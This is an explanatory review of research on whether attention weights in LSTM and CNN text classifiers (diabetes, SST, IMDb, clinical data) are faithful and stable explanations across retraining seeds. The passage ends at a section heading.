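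An invented example shows how such a token would block the search. Suppose the name of a diabetes drug has $s=10$ and a weight of 0.8, and every other token has $s=-2$. Then $S=7.6$ and the probability is 0.9995. No mixture of the other tokens alone can produce a probability close to this. To stay within 0.01 of the original probability, the alternative attention distribution must keep a weight of at least 0.55 on the drug name, which limits the JSD to about 0.24 in a long summary. A summary for a patient without diabetes may have no such word. If all its tokens have roughly the same negative $s$, the weight can be moved to any of them with little effect on the probability.

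A separate experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter fits this account. They trained the classifier with all attention weights fixed to be equal and compared it with ordinary attention. On Diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, the largest drop among their six datasets, but on SST it fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. Learned weights improve F1 so little on SST that the model's predictions there probably don't depend much on where the largest weight falls.

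Neither of the general explanations easily accounts for the exception. Diabetes is a single-text task, so the comparison with a gate gives no reason for it to differ from SST. Its hidden states are not unusually varied either. Mohankumar and colleagues report a conicity of 0.61, above the 0.46 for Anemia. But conicity measures similarity across all directions, while the prediction depends only on differences along $\theta$, so hidden states can be nearly parallel overall and still differ in the one direction that separates the two classes. The 0.61 is also an average over a dataset in which four in five summaries are negative, so it may not describe the positive ones well.

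### Removing the heaviest item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the largest weight more directly by setting it to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with the weight of another item chosen at random. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten ratings.

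Serrano and Smith altered only the last attention layer of each model. Some of their models apply attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, so the removed item is a whole sentence. Others apply attention once, to all the words of the text, so the removed item is a word. For the models with recurrent encoders, the table gives the share of test samples on which each removal changed the predicted class (added up from their published percentages).

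| Dataset | Heaviest sentence | Random sentence | Heaviest word | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

Removing the heaviest item has a larger effect than removing a random one in every setting, but this is an easy test to pass. If the removed item has weight $w$ and score $s_*$, and $\bar s$ is the weighted average score of everything else, removal changes the total by $w(\bar s-s_*)$. (With several classes, this holds for each class separately.) A random word in a long review has a tiny $w$, so removing it barely changes the total, whatever the word. Serrano and Smith call the clear gap in the word-level models unsurprising for this reason.

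The first and third columns are more informative, showing that removing the item with the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged in at least 85% of samples. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence is spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. They still found the result surprising for the sentence-level models, which typically have ten or fewer sentences to weight. The sentence with the largest weight may still have affected the prediction, since a prediction can become much less certain without changing class.

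They therefore also measured how far each removal shifted the predicted probabilities, and plotted the difference between the two shifts against the gap between the two weights. Even when the heaviest item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the difference in shifts was often close to zero. It rose only at still larger gaps, where one item holds most of the weight. The few cases in which the random item had more effect were mostly near ties. So items with very large weights tend to matter more in these models, although part of that rise comes from the factor $w$ and would appear even if weights were assigned to tokens at random.

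Removing items one at a time, heaviest first, gave a less favourable result. In the word-level recurrent models, changing the prediction often required removing a large fraction of the text. Serrano and Smith compared this order with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with an encoder, the samples where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

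Attention is better at picking the most influential item than at ranking all the items by influence. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset tested, removing the item with the largest weight changed the prediction more often than removing the item with the largest gradient. In all 24, the product of weight and gradient picked a more influential top item than attention alone, which makes sense if an item's effect depends on both its weight and its score.

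Jain and Wallace compared attention with measures of word importance using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that counts the order of hundreds of nearly irrelevant words as much as the order of the top few. On SST, the average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.4. They acknowledged that agreement might be strong for the top words only. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large values, and obtained 0.71 for an ordinary LSTM on the same dataset. The models and gradient calculations were not identical, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the difference. Gradients also aren't a ground truth for importance.

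The encoder also affects how often removing the word with the largest attention weight changes a prediction. When Serrano and Smith left out the encoder, so that each vector represented only its own word, removing that word changed 27.9% of IMDB predictions, up from 14.6%, and 27.3% of Amazon predictions, up from 7.9%. They infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over the hidden states of many others. On Yahoo Answers, however, the share fell from 9.3% to 6.5%.

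### The objection about detached weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace treated each alternative weight as a free number. In a trained model, a component computes the attention weights using parameters it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace also tailored a new distribution to every sample and never showed that any single model would produce all these distributions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might score the alternatives as unlikely.

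The objection is strongest against the search for a second heatmap that leaves the prediction unchanged. Jain and Wallace argued that such a heatmap is as good an explanation as the first, but the model computed only the first.

This objection is much weaker against shuffling and removal as tests of influence. To learn whether a weight affected the output, one has to change the weight and hold the rest fixed, even if the model would never have made that change. The main risk is that the altered average $h_\alpha$ is unlike any input the output layer received in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights partly to avoid this, since otherwise the average would shrink towards zero.

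One way to meet the objection is to train a model that produces the deviant weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate the base model's predictions while keeping their attention distributions far from the base model's. On IMDb, one such model reached an average JSD of 0.405 in attention with an average TVD of only 0.014 in predictions. At the same distance in attention, however, the trained models' predictions differed more from the base model's than they did under the per-sample search. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different attention distributions on question answering and natural language inference, which fits the larger effects of shuffling in two-text tasks.

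Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on the words they relied on. In one task, a model inferred a person's gender from a biography, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. A bidirectional LSTM reached 63.3% accuracy without the pronouns. When the pronouns were included and training penalised attention to them, accuracy was 100%, and their share of the attention fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth. This is partly because recurrent connections carry information from a pronoun to its neighbours. Any peak in such a model's attention is on a word other than the pronouns, even though the pronouns decide the answer. The model computed these weights itself. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the experiment shows that attention can mislead this badly but not how often it does.

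### From relevance to recurrence

The shuffling, search and removal experiments don't show whether a peak would recur after retraining, because they hold the hidden states and the output layer fixed, and training with another seed changes both. The deliberately trained models are also poor evidence, because their training objective differs from the base model's.

The same equations do suggest where to expect recurrence. Let $e_t=\phi(h_t,Q)$ be the score that the softmax turns into the weight $\alpha_t$. Differentiating the total gives

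$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_t}=\alpha_t\,(s_t-S).$$

Through this route, training changes a token's attention score only to the extent that its $s_t$ differs from the total. When all the tokens have similar values of $s$, the scores change little, and the random initial parameters may determine where a peak forms. When one token's value is far from the others, as a drug name's might be in the summary of a diabetic patient, training tends to favour that token in every run. This is only a conjecture, since the values of $s$ also change during training and may differ between seeds. If it is right, peaks in the positive diabetes summaries should survive retraining better than those in the negative ones.

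## Eight retrained classifiers sorted by largest weight

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained this kind of classifier eight times on the same diabetes summaries, keeping Jain and Wallace's architecture and settings and changing only the initialization seed. Their results therefore give a first indication of whether peaks recur more often in the positive class.

These runs were meant as a baseline for Jain and Wallace's search. A JSD of 0.5 between the original and alternative weights is remarkable only if retraining usually produces a much smaller JSD, such as 0.05.

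### The SST and Diabetes plots

Four of the published figure's six panels compare the base model with retrained instances, and the other two show Jain and Wallace's search repeated on SST and Diabetes. The text covers the retraining results for only those two datasets.

On SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter call the distributions "surprisingly robust" to a change of seed. They cite two panels for this, but according to the caption one of them shows the search, so only the other is evidence about retraining. On Diabetes, they say the negative class has relatively arbitrary distributions from one seed to the next. A separate study, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), also found attention on Diabetes especially unstable. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not comment on the positive class under retraining, though their singling out the negative class suggests that the positive one was more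 stable.

These descriptions cover whole classes, and the paper gives no mean, median or sample count for any bin. So it is unclear whether SST is robust in the high bins or mainly in the low ones, where a small JSD is weak evidence about the top word.

Text length also distorts the comparison between datasets. If a peak of 0.2 moves to another word and all the other words share the remaining weight evenly, the JSD is 0.05 in a 19-token SST sentence and 0.14 in an 1,858-token summary. In the low bins, SST would therefore look more robust than Diabetes even if peaks moved equally often in both. For a peak of 0.8, the values are 0.50 and 0.55, so the top bins are easier to compare. Comparing the two classes within Diabetes is safer still, as long as their summaries are about equally long.

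### What the baseline does to Jain and Wallace's argument

On negative diabetes summaries, Wiegreffe and Pinter find the distant weights from the search less impressive, because ordinary retraining also produces distant weights. But this makes a heatmap of such a summary harder to rely on. Retraining supplies several alternative heatmaps that models did compute, whereas Jain and Wallace had to construct one that no model had computed.

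Wiegreffe and Pinter write in the slides for their conference talk that attention might be bad for explanation if trained models can vary in attention while giving similar predictions. Attention seems to vary this way in the negative diabetes class, assuming that the instances' predictions were in fact similar. So the result weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence for that class but supports their conclusion about it.

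On SST, the baseline supports the case for attention. If retraining leaves the weights close to the original, the distant weights found by the search are unlike those that ordinary training produces.

### Do peaks recur where a few tokens signal the class?

Jain and Wallace suspected that a few tokens in positive diabetes summaries are highly predictive, which could also explain why the two classes differ under retraining. Every classifier would learn to attend to the drug name in a positive summary, but negative summaries would have no comparable token to draw the classifiers' attention to the same place.

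The derivative of the total $S$ given earlier extends to the usual cross-entropy loss $L$. With true label $y$ (1 for diabetes) and predicted probability $\hat y$, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}=(\hat y-y)\,\alpha_t\,(s_t-S).$$

For example, a positive summary might have 1,858 tokens with equal weights at the start of training, with $s=10$ for the drug name and $s=-2$ for every other token. Training then pushes the drug name's attention score up 1,857 times as strongly as it pushes any other token's score down. In a negative summary where every token has $s=-2$, training does not push any score. The weights there are a by-product of what the scoring function learned from other texts, and the largest weight may fall on whichever hidden state resembles a drug name in that instance. The example holds the values of $s$ fixed, but they change in real training.

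Wiegreffe and Pinter say that positive samples in detection tasks tend to contain a handful of indicative tokens. They use this to explain why a model trained to attend elsewhere has difficulty with such samples, but they do not apply it to the seeds. Extending it to retraining is an interpretation with little support. Of the four datasets they kept for their main experiments (Diabetes, Anemia, IMDb and SST), only Diabetes has a class defined by the absence of something. The stability of SST fits the interpretation, since both positive and negative reviews contain telling words, but most of the evidence comes from one class of one dataset.

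Class frequency could also explain the difference. Negative summaries outnumber positive ones by 6,381 to 1,353 in the training data, so the difference could depend more on which class is the default.

JSD also doesn't measure whether the second peak is sensible. Two instances that peak on "insulin" and "metformin" may be as far apart as two that peak on "insulin" and "the". *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that, for models trained to have distant attention, nobody can tell whether a high JSD reflects an alternative explanation or an adversarial one unless they know the plausible explanations for the dataset. Retrained instances have the same problem, which is hard to solve with ordinary text because, as *Is Attention Interpretation* (2022) notes, robust ground truths for token importance are difficult to build.

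Several checks would get around this, roughly in order of effort:

- List the top words. For each summary, count how many instances put their largest weight on the same word, treating repeated mentions as one. The positive summaries should show high agreement on words related to diabetes.
- Remove the signal. Replace those words with neutral ones in the positive summaries and run the trained instances again. Their peaks should now scatter as they do in the negative class.
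- Plant a signal. Insert a meaningless word into some of the texts and let it determine the label, first as the mark of the positive class and then, with new models, as the mark of the negative class. If stability follows the word when the label changes, class frequency is not the cause.

The plots for Anemia provide an easier test. Both of its classes, acute and chronic anemia, are diagnoses, so one would expect them to be more stable than the negative diabetes class, which is the absence of a diagnosis.

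### Stability and usefulness

A peak could survive retraining even if the model hardly uses it. When Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights to be equal, F1 fell by only 0.009 on SST. It fell by 0.023 on IMDb (from 0.902 to 0.879), 0.039 on Anemia (from 0.938 to 0.899) and 0.069 on Diabetes. They dropped two news datasets because attention made almost no difference there. They call SST borderline and cite its robustness to seeds as a reason for keeping it.

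That reasoning seems weak. SST has the most stable reported attention, but of these four datasets it is also the one where learned attention contributes least. Robust weights on SST may show that training reliably finds the same words, but those weights hardly affect the classifier's performance.

Attention may well be both useful and stable on positive diabetes summaries, so it would be too quick to conclude that it is stable only where it is useless. The F1 score here measures how well the classifier identifies positive summaries, so the large drop on Diabetes mostly concerns the positive class, while Wiegreffe and Pinter describe instability in the negative class.

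Text length helps explain why equal weights do more harm on Diabetes. If all tokens have equal weight and every token except a single drug name has $s=-2$, the drug name needs a score above 36 to make the total positive in a 19-token text, and above 3,714 in a 1,858-token text. An LSTM can partly avoid this problem by passing information about the drug name to the hidden states of other tokens.

### Reusing the weights in a simpler model

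Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights carry information beyond the model that produced them. They built a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) classifier that processes each token separately, then averages the token vectors using weights supplied from outside in both training and testing. They compared equal weights, weights the MLP learned itself, weights from the base LSTM, and weights from an LSTM trained to attend elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores.

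| Weights used by the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| From the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| From an LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On every dataset, the MLP does better with the base LSTM's attention weights than with equal weights or weights it learns itself. On Diabetes, the MLP with the LSTM's weights also beats the LSTM with equal weights, 0.753 to 0.706. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary overall, and it is strongest on the dataset where attention matters most.

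The MLP's gain is weaker evidence about peaks. The MLP received whole distributions, so the gain could come partly from low weights on irrelevant tokens. The LSTM had also read the whole text before it computed the weights, so the weights could indicate which class it would predict. For example, if it put large weights on full stops only in summaries it classified as negative, the MLP could learn to treat a heavily weighted full stop as a sign of the negative class. Giving the MLP the weights from each retrained classifier in turn would show whether different heatmaps are equally useful, but the paper reports no such comparison.

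The last row shows that an LSTM's attention weight can be only loosely tied to its word. On IMDb, the LSTM trained to attend elsewhere reached an F1 of 0.905, but using its weights lowered the MLP's F1 to 0.700. Presumably the recurrent encoder had carried the evidence to the words that received the weight. Anemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to indicative tokens that kept the displaced weights closer to the base model's. But the average JSD was 0.576 on Anemia and 0.615 on IMDb, a small difference to explain such different results.

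### Models trained to attend elsewhere

The displaced weights come from a model trained on the base model's predictions. For each sample, its loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the base model. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the new model more for moving its attention away. The table shows three settings: no reward, the most accurate model with an average JSD above 0.4, and $\lambda=0.001$. Each cell gives the average JSD, then F1.

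| Dataset | $\lambda=0$ | Best with JSD above 0.4 | $\lambda=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 / 0.779 | 0.409 / 0.775 | 0.646 / 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.056 / 0.936 | 0.481 / 0.942 | 0.576 / 0.938 |
| IMDb | 0.043 / 0.906 | 0.405 / 0.906 | 0.615 / 0.905 |
| SST | 0.075 / 0.816 | 0.514 / 0.823 | 0.623 / 0.815 |

With $\lambda=0$ the models only copy the base model's predictions, and their attention still ends up fairly close to the base model's. They are not strictly retrained instances, because they learned from predictions instead of the true labels, but their average JSD from the base model limits how often large peaks can have moved. If two models each put at least 0.9 of their attention on different tokens, their JSD is at least 0.368, so a peak can have moved this way in at most 12% of the IMDb reviews and 27% of the diabetes summaries.

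The Diabetes model with an average JSD of 0.409 was as accurate as the base model, at 0.775. Its attention may have changed only on the negative summaries, which make up 1,295 of the 1,614 in the test set, so this result doesn't prove that attention on Diabetes is easy to displace. If the negative summaries averaged a JSD of 0.51, the overall average would be 0.409 even with no change on the positive ones. At $\lambda=0.001$, attention on the positive summaries must have changed too, because their JSD would have to average at least 0.45 even if every negative summary had the maximum. But F1 at this setting drops to 0.690, from 0.759 at the next lower setting.

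Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in predictions against the distance in attention for each class. For positive diabetes summaries, the class they had expected to be hardest to displace, the curve was nearly concave, so even modest shifts in attention noticeably changed the predictions. Both results fit the indicator-token explanation, though they come from deliberately displacing attention, not from changing the seed.

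On SST, by contrast, raising $\lambda$ by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, increased the average JSD from 0.150 to 0.514 while the average TVD stayed at 0.036. Evidently, an equally good solution with very different attention exists. If ordinary retraining still produces similar weights, the more likely cause is the path training takes, rather than any need for those weights.

### Evidence that a rerun could add

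Attention on SST may not be stable. Hu and colleagues report heavy tails for ordinary attention on SST in their own binned test and call it unstable. It could be described as either stable or unstable if most sentences have a low JSD and a minority have a high one, but without figures for each bin, it is impossible to tell whether that minority includes sentences with large weights.

All of Wiegreffe and Pinter's models are also LSTMs with one attention layer, trained on English texts with two possible labels. In their talk, they describe the results as highly task-dependent, and in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) they caution against applying the same view of attention weights to every case.

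Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report top-token agreement, but measuring it would take little compute. Their retraining script covers all six of their original datasets. Each model took 10 to 120 minutes to train, nearly always on a single graphics card, so training eight seeds on each of the four main datasets would take at most 64 hours.

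## Ten, a hundred and a thousand retrained models

Two other studies trained more instances than Wiegreffe and Pinter did. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Pranava Madhyastha and Rishabh Jain (not the Jain of Jain and Wallace) trained ten instances of each text classifier, and a hundred on three of their datasets. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained a thousand on patient data. Neither study sorted samples by maximum attention weight, so their results are weaker evidence about peaks than you would expect from the number of models.

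Madhyastha and Jain reused Jain and Wallace's code and seven of their datasets. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) as well as the bidirectional LSTM. Each hidden state in the CNN depends on at most seven neighbouring words, so a weight in its heatmap belongs to a short stretch of text, unlike a weight in the LSTM's heatmap. Their opening illustration shows two CNNs that classify a text's sentiment correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. One chosen example can't show how often this happens, so they also used two measures.

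### Relative entropy and Jaccard distance

Relative entropy is the KL term from the definition of the JSD, computed directly between two instances' attention distributions. Madhyastha and Jain averaged it over pairs of instances, so no single base model could distort the result. Ten instances form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

Unlike the JSD, relative entropy has no upper limit, and it depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose a peak of 0.8 moves to another word and the remaining words share the rest evenly. The relative entropy is 3.4 in a 19-token SST sentence and 7.1 in a 1,858-token diabetes summary. It is higher in the summary because the second instance leaves only about a ten-thousandth of its attention on the old peak. For a peak of 0.2 the values are 0.23 and 1.23, so the same change gives a value two to five times as large in the longer text.

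The other measure ignores the size of the weights. Madhyastha and Jain listed the 20% of tokens with the largest weights in each instance and computed the Jaccard distance between the lists $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathcal J=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The list has about four words for an SST sentence of average length. If two instances share three of the four, the distance between them is 40%, and if they share two, it is 67%. Two random lists would share 4% of all tokens and together cover 36%, so the distance expected by chance is about $1-4/36$, or 89%.

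### How much the important words differed

Madhyastha and Jain report that, on average, 40 to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds. They don't define this percentage. If it is the Jaccard distance, two instances share between 57% and 75% of their lists. If it is the part of each list missing from the other, they share between 40% and 60%. Chance would give 20%, so on either reading the instances agree well above chance, but the heatmap still changes from run to run.

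These lists are a poor guide to whether a peak recurs, especially in long texts. A diabetes summary of average length has 372 tokens in its top 20%. Suppose every instance puts 0.9 of its attention on the same drug name and orders the other tokens at random. The peak recurs in every instance, but the expected Jaccard distance between lists is 89%, the same as for entirely random lists. In a 19-token sentence with lists of four, a shared peak lowers the expected distance from 87% to 76%. Two instances can also have identical lists but different top words.

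Madhyastha and Jain chose the top 20% because most of the remaining weights are close to zero. But when there is a strong peak, most of the weights in the top 20% are close to zero too. If one token in an average diabetes summary has a weight of 0.9, the others average about 0.00005 each, and a reader of the heatmap would not see any difference between the second-ranked token and the thousandth.

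Diabetes had the highest relative entropy and SST was at the low end, which fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that attention on negative diabetes summaries was relatively arbitrary across seeds. Text length surely contributes to this gap, given how relative entropy works, and it may also matter with other measures. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compares relevance scores, which rate each word's contribution to the prediction, from BERT models with two different initializations. The initialization had only a limited effect on the scores, but the scores for longer sentences were less consistent.

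Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the anemia summaries are even longer, but Diabetes was less stable. This fits the idea that words naming a diagnosis attract attention in every run.

Some of the disagreement in attention on Diabetes may also come from models that had learned the task less well. Across ten CNNs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.26 percentage points on Diabetes and 0.98 on Anemia. For the LSTMs, the figures were 1.44 and 0.49. But stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable attention, since Madhyastha and Jain describe attention as somewhat less stable in the LSTMs than in the CNNs, even though the LSTMs' accuracy on Diabetes varied less.

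The runs with a hundred seeds covered SST, IMDb and AgNews (a dataset of news articles) and showed similar patterns, so an odd set of ten seeds probably didn't produce the instability. They didn't cover Diabetes, where a larger sample would have been most useful. Using more seeds also makes the average relative entropy more precise, but no more informative about where the largest weight falls.

### Confident predictions are not confident attention

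Madhyastha and Jain sorted their samples into bins by the predicted probability of the positive class, not by attention weight, so their plots don't test large weights, though they are easy to mistake for that test. Each bin spans 0.1, and the outermost bins contain the most confident predictions, negative at one end and positive at the other.

A confident prediction doesn't require a large attention weight. The sum $\sum_t\alpha_t s_t$ determines the prediction, and it depends on the token scores $s_t$ as well as the weights. If every token has $s_t=5$, the probability is 0.993 even when the attention is uniform, so the text would be in an outer bin. If one token holds 0.9 of the attention but has $s_t=0$, and the others average zero, the probability is 0.5 and the text would be in the middle.

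The two kinds of confidence may still occur together in practice. In a positive diabetes summary, a large weight on a drug name with a high score raises both. To measure how often that happens, someone could record the maximum attention weight of every sample and sort the samples by both probability and maximum weight. With ten bins for probability and four for maximum weight, each cell would hold an average of 40 Diabetes test summaries. This would need new training runs but no new design, because the seeds and the code are public.

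Sorting by prediction helps with a problem in Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison, where different attention might simply accompany different predictions. Madhyastha and Jain found that predicted probabilities varied little between seeds overall and, as one would expect, varied most near 0.5. In the outer bins the retrained models mostly agree about the answer, so different predictions could not easily explain any large differences in attention there. Madhyastha and Jain expected relative entropy to be close to zero and found that it was not, but they discuss whole datasets and not individual bins.

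### Averaging the parameters during training

Madhyastha and Jain suspected that different seeds give training different starting points and paths, which lead to different solutions. To counter this, they smooth the path with aggressive stochastic weight averaging, where "weight" means a network parameter, not an attention weight. Their technique modifies an existing method that averages parameters only late in training, at widely spaced points.

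The aggressive version starts at once. After every update, it adds the current parameters $P$ to a running average $\bar P$:

$$\bar P\leftarrow\bar P+\frac{P-\bar P}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the number of updates so far. At the end of each epoch, one full pass through the training data, the average replaces the model's parameters, and the next epoch starts from there. With 7,734 training summaries in batches of 32, the Diabetes models make about 242 updates per epoch, so a single unusual batch has little effect on where the next epoch begins. A second version adds the current parameters to the average only when they have moved further than they recently did on average. It performed about as well or slightly better.

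The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over ten seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary training | Averaging at every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | SST | 82.0 (1.01) | 82.5 (0.39) |
| CNN | Diabetes | 87.4 (2.26) | 85.9 (0.25) |
| LSTM | SST | 81.9 (1.11) | 82.0 (0.60) |
| LSTM | Diabetes | 87.7 (1.44) | 87.7 (0.60) |

Across the six two-class datasets, averaging reduced the CNNs' standard deviation by a mean of 72%. The largest reduction was 89%, on Diabetes, but mean accuracy there fell by 1.5 points. That loss matters because a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would already reach 80.2%.

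Averaging also brought the attention distributions closer together. In one reported case with CNNs, average relative entropy fell by about 60%. Flatter attention would also lower this figure, so the fall doesn't show that 60% fewer peaks moved. For example, if a peak of 0.40 moves to another word in the nine-word line that begins with "brilliant", and the other words share the rest evenly, the relative entropy is 0.54. If averaging lowered the peak to 0.28 and it moved just as often, relative entropy would fall by 60%.

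Flattening probably isn't the full explanation, because Madhyastha and Jain report that averaging consistently improved the Jaccard distance too. That measure uses only the order of the weights, so the instances' highest-weighted words must have overlapped more. We don't know whether the top word also matched more often.

The method never combines parameters from different runs, so it should dampen the effect of batch order more directly than the effect of different starting points. Madhyastha and Jain did not separate the two. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested other ways to reduce variation between runs. Many made no apparent difference, but two helped without lengthening training: a fast way of building an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, and averaging predictions over altered copies of the input.

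Averaging attention weights over an ensemble could make disagreement between its members visible. If half the members put 0.8 on "brilliant" and half put 0.8 on "moving", with the remaining weight spread evenly, each member's heatmap would have a single large peak, but the averaged heatmap would have two moderate weights of about 0.41.

### A thousand models of patient data

Yadav and Subbian trained 1,000 randomly initialized variants of an LSTM with attention on clinical time series, which record many measurements of a patient over time. The tasks were to predict death and to classify patients by severity. The attention heatmaps cover feature-time pairs, such as blood pressure at a particular moment. The attention scores for individual samples were significantly inconsistent across the variants, and on visual inspection, the models did not appear to focus consistently on the same pairs.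 Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for interpreting clinical decisions based on such data.

The abstract gives no dataset or figure for consistency, and it does not distinguish large weights from small ones. "Not consistently" could describe anything from near-chance agreement to a fairly stable focus with exceptions. If 95% of the models peaked on the same pair for one patient, 50 of the thousand would still peak elsewhere. The study's large number of models therefore strengthens the case against consistent attention in general, but the abstract does not estimate how often a large weight recurs.

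Large inputs make such an estimate more necessary and harder to judge by eye. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), a separate paper by the same two researchers, uses an intensive-care dataset with 231 features measured at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 feature-time pairs. If a single softmax covered that many pairs, one pair's score would have to exceed all the others by about 14 to receive a weight of 0.75, compared with 4.0 for a word in a 19-token sentence. Consecutive steps are five minutes apart, so a peak could also move to the next step, which holds nearly the same information. Counting that as a change of focus would make the models look less consistent than they are.

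Some of the thousand models may also have failed to learn the task. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports such a failure in predicting intensive-care mortality. On one database, four of five runs reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but the fifth reached only 0.61. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived, and 0.5 is chance.) Such failures were a bigger problem where deaths were rarer. If one in five of a large set of models fails like this, 36% of all pairs include at least one failed model, whose attention is not worth interpreting. A consistency figure should therefore cover only models that pass a minimum standard.

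*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), a reproducibility study that covers mortality, length of stay and specific conditions, is more favourable to clinical attention. It concludes that attention, "when leveraged properly", is an efficient and effective tool for interpretation on all its tasks. The two conclusions could both be right if attention shows what a given model relies on and different models rely on different things.

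### Could each heatmap be true of its own model?

Madhyastha and Jain believe that the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed, at least in models that perform well. The natural reply is that this is a requirement for the models, not for the explanations. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis from different symptoms, and each can honestly report which one was decisive. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly argue, against Jain and Wallace, that attention scores provide an explanation, not the only possible one. This is easier to accept for retrained models, because each computes its own heatmaps.

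Explanations that don't use attention weights directly give the reply some support. Madhyastha and Jain also measured the gradient of the output with respect to each word's representation, and the results varied between seeds in much the same way, with Diabetes again less stable than SST. But this evidence isn't independent, because the gradients pass through the attention mechanism, and a word with a tiny attention weight will often have a small gradient too.

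Their third method, LIME, is better evidence because it treats the model as a black box. It alters the input, measures how the predictions change and fits a simple linear model to the results. On SST and AgNews, LIME's most influential words also differed between seeds. But LIME alters the input at random, so it can give different answers for the same model, which may explain some of the variation.

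*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes an experiment that separates these two sources of variation, though with a different explanation method that also involves chance. For each of several online courses, the researchers trained five bidirectional LSTMs with different seeds and found no difference in performance. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course by looking for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Feature importance varied widely when they changed the model's seed, but much less when they changed only the explanation method's seed, and on two courses hardly at all. This suggests that equally good models respond to different features, as the reply requires. The experiment doesn't show that attention weights would identify those features.

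Even if the reply is right, it limits what a heatmap can be used for. A developer can use an explanation that holds for only one classifier to find out why that classifier made a mistake, but a doctor can't use it to learn which part of a record indicates diabetes, because another training run might have highlighted something else. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, regard such differences as a potentially significant barrier to using deep learning in healthcare and finance. If a hospital retrains its model, the explanation for a patient could change even though the record and the prediction stay the same.

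The reply is also only a possibility until someone tests each heatmap against its own model. *CVTA* (2026) includes such a test of its attention-based model for irregular time series, also called CVTA. The researchers set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the change in prediction error, then did the same for the three least attended. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the researchers judge the weights to be faithful. Part of that result is arithmetic, as in Serrano and Smith's removals, because setting a tiny weight to zero can hardly change the prediction error, whatever information the variable contains.

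*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) proposes a metric for language models that correlates the distance between two differently seeded models' attention weights with the distance between their explanations. A high correlation would fit the reply, but the metric averages attention over layers, which can hide a peak that occurs in only one layer. Long texts could also increase both distances and produce a correlation on their own.

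A more direct test would use samples on which two instances have large peaks on different words, say "brilliant" in instance A and "moving" in instance B. It would delete each word in turn, rerun both instances, and record the change in the total before it becomes a probability. Deleting words, unlike setting attention weights to zero, doesn't automatically favour the word with the larger weight. If A reacts more to losing "brilliant" and B to losing "moving", each heatmap shows something particular to its model. If both react equally to both words, the choice of peak is arbitrary even though the words matter. If neither reacts, the peaks may be irrelevant, or the rest of the text may contain enough evidence to compensate for the missing word. Deleting both words together, and then other words with similar meanings, would help distinguish these two explanations.

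## Training attention to be stable

Hu and colleagues set out to make attention stable, whereas parameter averaging made it more stable as a by-product. They consider ordinary attention too unstable to be a faithful explanation and propose a replacement called SEAT (Stable and Explainable Attention). By definition, SEAT changes only how the model produces its attention weights, not the encoder or the output layer. They compare SEAT with ordinary attention in several tests, including the binned comparison of retrained instances.

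### Three conditions

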